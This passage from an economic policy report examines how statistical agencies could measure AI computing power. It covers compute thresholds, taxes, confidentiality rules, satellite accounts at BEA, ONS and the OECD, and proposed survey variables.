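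Thresholds are a useful filter as long as the largest training runs still tend to produce the most capable models. They would fail if developers could reach the frontier by improving old models with little additional compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would rely much more on the count, using it to trigger a pause in AI development. An error would then stop a project or let a dangerous one continue, so the objections about verification and algorithmic progress are far more serious for that proposal.

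### What errors in official statistics would change

Errors in the national accounts barely affect training-compute thresholds, because developers count FLOP from their own records. If BEA corrected its price index for computers, no model would cross a threshold as a result.

Thresholds in dollars are more exposed to errors in price data when regulators update them. The FRONTIER Act requires the regulator to consider inflation, hardware efficiency and the cost of training. If the price of compute fell by 30 percent a year, $1 billion would buy about twice as much compute after two years. BEA's price index for business computers rose slightly in 2024 and 2025, so a regulator who relied on it would conclude that $1 billion bought slightly less.

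Inventories of computing power can mislead if governments use the real stock of computers instead of a count of chips, because the real stock depends on the price index. In the earlier example of three years of server spending, the stock was 59 percent larger when the price index fell by 30 percent a year than when it fell by 2 percent. A country's capacity could appear to stagnate while its installed FLOP per second multiplied.

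Export controls depend on the technical specifications of each chip, which the national accounts do not record. Trade statistics could help in judging whether the controls work, but US export figures leave out chips that Nvidia sells from Taiwan to foreign server makers, so those figures could show almost no sales to a country that was receiving thousands of chips. Import figures from the destination country would help more, but trade categories do not separate AI chips from other semiconductors.

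A compute tax could be based on spending or on the quantity of compute used. Korinek and McKelvey's estimates imply that an H100-equivalent rented for about $3.90 an hour in 2023 and $2.30 in 2025, as newer chips did more work per dollar. A tax of 10 cents per H100-equivalent hour would have been 2.6 percent of the rental price in 2023 and 4.3 percent in 2025. Its revenue would have grown almost tenfold, from about $1 billion to $9.4 billion, while revenue from a tax on spending would have grown sixfold.

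Errors in official price indexes would not change what a company owed under a tax on physical units of compute, since the bill would be based on metered use. They would make the government's revenue forecasts too low, because the forecasts would miss much of the growth in compute. A tax on spending would be hardest to apply to compute that companies produce for themselves, which has no invoice. Tax officials would have to estimate its value, much as statisticians estimate the user cost of capital, and errors in the estimate would carry over into the tax bill. Any of these taxes could also push companies to rent their compute abroad.

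### Statistical confidentiality

The law generally forbids regulators from checking a developer's figures against its answers to a government survey. The United Nations' principles for official statistics require agencies to keep data on individual companies strictly confidential and use it only for statistical purposes. Under the U.S. Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, answers that an agency collected with a promise of confidentiality cannot be used for regulation or law enforcement unless the respondent consents. An official who knowingly discloses them can go to prison.

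The rule protects the statistics, because a company that feared a fine or a tax bill would have a reason to understate how many chips it has, making the national totals less reliable. Regulators therefore need their own powers to collect information, such as the European Commission's power under the AI Act to request it from developers.

Confidentiality also limits what agencies can publish when a few companies own most of the equipment. Suppose four companies have AI servers in one state worth $50 billion, $30 billion, $6 billion and $2 billion. If an agency published the total of $88 billion, the second-largest company could subtract its own $30 billion and learn that the largest had at most $58 billion, which is 16 percent above the true figure. Agencies withhold a total when a competitor could use it to estimate another company's figure too closely.

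If the agency withholds one state's figure, it must often withhold at least one more, because otherwise anyone could find the missing figure by subtracting the other states from the national total. Detailed tables on AI servers could lose many of their most interesting entries as a result. BEA already marks withheld figures with a "(D)" in its tables on multinational companies.

An agency can publish more if it combines several states or types of chip, or if the dominant companies agree to disclosure. The EU's data-centre scheme keeps reports from individual sites confidential and publishes national and EU-wide totals. These totals are enough to estimate a country's capacity, but not to tell whether a particular company has a cluster large enough to cross a training threshold.

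## What an official compute account could contain

BEA has used satellite accounts, which leave GDP itself unchanged, to measure several parts of the economy that its standard categories do not show. It estimates that the marine economy made up 1.8 percent of US GDP in 2022 and the digital economy 10.0 percent. Statisticians could measure AI computing in the same way, but they would have to collect much of the data first.

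### How statisticians build a satellite account

BEA starts most satellite accounts from its supply and use tables. Highfill and colleagues describe three steps. Statisticians define the subject and pick out the products in the tables that belong to it. If a product category also contains unrelated goods, they use outside data to estimate the relevant share. They then trace which industries make the products and calculate those industries' contribution to GDP, their employment and their pay.

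Suppose software publishers have $600 billion of output and $360 billion of value added, and company reports suggest that $30 billion of the output is AI services. That is 5 percent of output, so the account would attribute the same share of the industry's value added, or $18 billion, to AI.

This shortcut assumes that AI services need the same mix of inputs as other software, but they probably need much more computing. If AI developers spent two-thirds of their revenue on rented servers and other inputs, their value added would be only $10 billion, and an account that also covered the cloud companies would count the other $8 billion twice. The 5 percent share would also go out of date quickly. Carollo and colleagues find that companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast and now make up a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

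The definition of AI matters most for hardware. The US Patent and Trademark Office includes AI hardware in its definition, whereas ONS defines AI as a capability of computer programs. Statisticians who followed ONS's wording literally would leave out the servers, which make up most of the cost of an AI data centre.

In ONS's terminology, a thematic account rearranges figures already in the national accounts, while an extended account goes beyond them, as environmental accounts do. A compute account would need to do both, because spending on servers is already in the national accounts but the number of chips and the hours they run are not. Environmental accounts are a useful precedent because they already report energy use in physical units.

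Regrouping existing figures cannot fill their gaps. US exports exclude Nvidia's income from chips made and sold abroad, so any regrouping of the same tables would exclude it too.

### What BEA has done so far

The January 2025 framework by Highfill and colleagues covers chip manufacturing, software publishing, computer and data services, and R&D. They looked for data on each and found serious drawbacks in every source. The market research firm IDC sells revenue figures for AI hardware and software, but BEA might need special funding to buy them. Annual reports from companies such as Nvidia are free, but they do not always separate American from foreign production, and their level of detail changes from year to year.

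Another option is BLS data on the pay of data scientists and similar staff in software companies. Highfill and colleagues suggest that this pay could serve as an upper limit for estimates of AI software production, because these employees also do other work. It may not be an upper limit for companies that spend more on compute than on staff.

Government agencies have asked companies about AI only occasionally. In a National Science Foundation survey for 2019, 2,590 companies reported spending on AI research. In another survey, about 0.5 percent of private firms said they had sold AI technology between 2016 and 2018. Agencies can evidently collect such data, but these results are too old to measure the current boom.

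*Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, an April 2026 policy brief by Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, proposed the same three steps and described the same gaps in the data.

BEA nevertheless announced soon afterwards, in a June blog post (Arora, 2026), that it would release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. Arora's list of what AI production includes starts with data-centre construction, algorithm development and energy use. That is broader than the 2025 framework, under which one could argue for including data-centre construction. The difference is large, since spending on data-centre construction was running at $58 billion a year in early 2026.

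As of late November 2026, BEA still listed the statistics as planned and had published no figures. An executive order of September 29 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout the executive branch, so BEA now calls what it plans to measure the "SI economy".

### Britain and the European Union

British statisticians cannot separate out data centres either, partly because ONS classes investment by the owner's main industry and a business can cover many sites in a single survey return. The asset categories also do not distinguish a data centre's servers from office computers.

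The lack of detail makes Britain's recent figures hard to interpret. Imports of computers and communications equipment rose by £4.7 billion between 2024 and 2025, but ONS cannot say how much went to data centres. An ONS estimate of business investment in digital infrastructure rose from £6.3 billion in 2019 to £11.6 billion in 2024 (City AM, *Digital investment nearly doubles since 2019 yet AI's growth contributions questioned*), but it includes cables and software as well as data centres. Allas (2026) found in *AI and growth* that real business investment grew by 3.7 percent a year in the two years to mid-2026, up from 0.5 percent in the previous two years, but the official data provided only suggestive evidence that AI was a cause.

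Electricity records have been more informative. Britain's energy department matched meter readings to data centres that serve outside customers. It counted 221 in 2020 and 239 in 2024, an increase of 8 percent, while their electricity use rose 41 percent to 4.5 terawatt-hours. A count of buildings would have missed most of the growth. The method leaves out data centres that companies run for themselves and does not separate AI from other computing.

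ONS is compiling an AI thematic account and published its approach in September in *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in the UK Economy using a thematic account* (2026).

The OECD has estimated total AI investment without new surveys. In *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025) multiplied national figures for categories such as software, R&D and equipment by an "AI intensity coefficient" for each category. They derived the coefficients from patents, university programmes and workforce statistics. For example, if a country invested €100 billion in software and the coefficient was 4 percent, its AI software investment would be €4 billion.

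The EU invested an estimated €257 billion in AI in 2023, with a range of €220 billion to €294 billion. Skills accounted for 41 percent of the total, data and equipment for 37 percent, R&D for 13 percent and other intellectual property for 9 percent. National accounts do not treat education and training as investment, so the total is not comparable with official investment figures. The R&D part was about €33 billion, compared with roughly €90 billion in the United States.

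The range understates the uncertainty. Fonteneau and colleagues cite an earlier European Commission estimate of €12.7 billion to €16 billion for 2020, which had grown by at most 28 percent in a year. Three more years at that rate would bring the upper end to about €34 billion, so most of the gap between the two estimates must come from different definitions of AI investment.

The coefficients are also a weak guide to computing power. If a country bought many AI servers but filed few AI patents and trained few specialists, the method would underestimate its investment in equipment. The method is reasonable for comparing broad national efforts, but it can't replace a count of chips.

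### Proposals for reform

Economists have put forward several plans for measuring AI better, and they differ mainly in what they want to measure.

Brookings proposes an index of how much AI people use. AI companies already meter the tokens their models process, so they could convert the counts into a common unit and report totals by industry and region. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency, would set the counting rules. The index would be available sooner than any survey and would show how heavily firms use AI, while most surveys only record whether they use it.

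Token counts are a poor measure of value. Suppose a law firm's staff ask a chatbot 1,000 questions that take 500 tokens each, while a software firm's agent uses 5 million tokens to write one program. A token index would score the software firm ten times higher, whichever firm gained more. It would also miss companies that run open models on their own servers, unless they reported their use too.

In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, a report for the think tank Economic Innovation Group, Goldschlag doubts that AI companies could sort their customers by industry. Industry codes apply to individual sites, but an AI company's customer may be a corporation with hundreds of sites. Goldschlag proposes that AI companies share customer information with statistical agencies, which could match it to their own confidential business records. This is more realistic because the agencies already have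 the industry codes.

Most of Goldschlag's eleven recommendations concern jobs and AI adoption. For a compute account, the most useful part of the report is its description of the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which replaced seven older business surveys, including the one on capital spending. The 2025 edition includes a question about spending on AI technologies, and some respondents answer separately for each site, so the survey could also show where the spending takes place. However, the 2024 results had not been published by mid-2026, so at the same pace the first AI figures would not come out before the second half of 2027.

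Brookings proposes that, after its index is introduced, BEA record AI chips, data-centre equipment and cloud infrastructure as a separate subcategory in the accounts, and work with other countries on tables that trace AI inputs across borders. Brookings also wants the accounts to reflect hidden costs, such as greater exposure to cyberattacks. There is no agreed way to value those costs, so including them early would probably delay the other changes.

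In a Peterson Institute brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) urge the statistical agencies to start building AI satellite accounts now, while the sector is still small in dollar terms, and to work with other countries, industry and researchers. They also want economic projections to include measures of AI capacity.

The case for starting early is strong because statistics on a new subject take years to build and past stocks of chips will be hard to reconstruct. Korinek and McKelvey's total, AI GDP, is a poor starting point because its real growth depends heavily on the choice of token price index. Chips and hours are much easier to measure than the quality of AI's answers.

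### The variables in a compute account

The table lists the variables a compute account could record, with a possible source for each and the error each would help to correct. Most of the sources are company records that agencies do not currently collect.

| Variable | Possible source | Error it would help to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Chips installed, by model | Yearly survey of large data-centre operators, checked against electricity meters | National capacity inferred from chip sales and press reports |
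| Price paid and quantity bought | Purchase records of cloud companies and server makers | Price indexes that barely fall while chips improve, and a capital stock that is too small as a result |
| Age and retirement date | Companies' registers of their own equipment | Service lives estimated for older kinds of computer |
| Hours in use | Operators' monitoring systems | Idle servers counted as productive capital |
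| Training or inference | AI developers' scheduling records | The assumption of an equal split, and compute missing from investment in models |
| Owner | Lease and financing contracts | Servers recorded under real estate or finance, or counted twice |
| Location | Survey answers for each site | Exports of computing that follow payments instead of machines |
| User | Cloud companies' customer records, matched to agencies' business records | Productivity gains attributed to the wrong industry |

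Several of these variables would let statisticians check the others. Suppose a country's data centres held 400,000 H100-equivalents at the start of a year, and operators then bought 300,000, retired 30,000 and sent 20,000 abroad. The stock at the end should be 650,000. If operators reported only 600,000 in use, statisticians would know to look for the other 50,000 in warehouses or unfinished buildings. At $37,500 per chip (an eighth of the price of the $300,000 server) and a user cost of 40 percent, counting those idle chips as in use would overstate capital services by $750 million a year.

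The price data would probably improve the existing statistics most. If the largest buyers reported every quarter what they paid for each chip model, BLS could combine those prices with scores from industry speed tests to estimate a hedonic index. Public data are only a partial substitute. A Federal Reserve note uses South Korean semiconductor export prices as a guide to memory costs, because Samsung and SK Hynix make about 70 percent of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. Those prices help explain why servers became more expensive in 2026, but they do not measure how much better the servers became.

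The split between training and inference would be the hardest variable to collect well, because developers also use inference to generate training data and test new models. An agency would need a rule for classifying this work, perhaps by the purpose of the project. The totals would still be better than the present assumption that training and inference each account for half.

None of these variables would reveal Nvidia's missing exports. To measure them, BEA would have to ask chip designers how much they earn from chips sold between foreign countries and what they pay their foreign contractors, but only a few companies would have to answer.

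### Objections

BEA does not always have the money for satellite accounts. Highfill and colleagues explain that the agency usually funds them through budget initiatives approved by Congress or agreements with other agencies. Developing a new account takes economists, computer specialists and often private data, and can take years. An account can also lapse. The latest edition of the digital economy account listed on BEA's *Digital Economy* page dates from December 2023 and stops at 2022, before most of the AI boom.

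The agencies also have other urgent work. The Tony Blair Institute's *Building a Future-Ready Evidence Base in the UK* supports ONS's efforts to restore trust in its core statistics, but warns that a programme focused mainly on past failures could leave Britain unprepared for AI. A new account would compete with that work for staff. The agencies should improve price indexes for computers before building a full account, since better indexes would improve the core statistics too.

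A compute survey would cover only a small number of companies, which would make it cheap to run but vulnerable to missing responses. The Census Bureau's biweekly business survey gets answers from only 10 to 15 percent of the firms it contacts and can still estimate national shares, because no single firm matters much. In a compute survey, losing one operator with a fifth of the country's chips would ruin the total. BEA's voluntary questions about cloud trade drew a low response, so answers would probably have to be compulsory. Operators must already track their chips to schedule work and bill customers, so a yearly count should take little effort. Customer records are more sensitive, and companies would need strong guarantees of confidentiality.

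Definitions of AI change quickly. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods and services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. According to Goldschlag, the share answering yes rose from 10 to 17 percent. Estimates of the share of firms using AI in 2025 ranged from 9 to 78 percent across sources.

A compute account would avoid much of this difficulty, because a company can report how many chips of each model it owns without deciding what counts as AI. Statisticians could publish the total number of chips above a certain speed and recalculate earlier years whenever they changed that threshold. The count would include some chips used for graphics or scientific simulation, but that is a smaller problem than a definition of AI that changes every year or two.

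There is also a good case for leaving headline GDP alone. Governments and investors need a series that they can compare over decades and between countries. Published estimates of the yearly fall in AI prices range from 7 percent to more than 97 percent, and official growth figures should not depend on choosing among them. Experimental measures of AI output therefore belong in a satellite account.

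The argument for a side account is much weaker for errors in applying existing rules. Chip designers' foreign sales should count as exports under the IMF manual, and price indexes are already supposed to reflect quality. Correcting these errors only in a side account would leave a known bias in the main figures.

### New tables, new data and new rules

Some improvements need only a new table. BEA could publish its existing figures for computers, data-centre construction, software and computer trade together every quarter, as Federal Reserve economists have done. BLS could separate computers from photocopiers and medical instruments in its main productivity release, as the joint production account already does. In May 2026, BEA expanded its statistics on the domestic and imported content of goods and services, which now cover each major component of GDP. If the underlying tables are detailed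 enough, BEA could add a row for computer investment to replace the import shares that economists now assume.

A price index for AI chips, the correction for Nvidia and most of the variables in the compute account need new data but no change to the rules. The same is true of the separate item for AI within software, because the 2025 SNA already provides for it and agencies lack only the figures. Adding questions to existing surveys would be the quickest way to collect the data, though Highfill and colleagues expect even this to take many years.

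A smaller group of problems needs new or clearer rules rather than more data. Statisticians have to decide whether a five-year reservation of a chip cluster is a lease or a service, and whether a model that its developer replaces after ten months is an asset. They also need a common rule for dividing a training project between research, software and data, so that no country counts it twice or leaves it out. Countries should agree on these points. If a US company reserved an Irish provider's cluster, and Ireland treated the reservation as a service while the United States treated it as a lease, both countries would record the same servers as their own investment.
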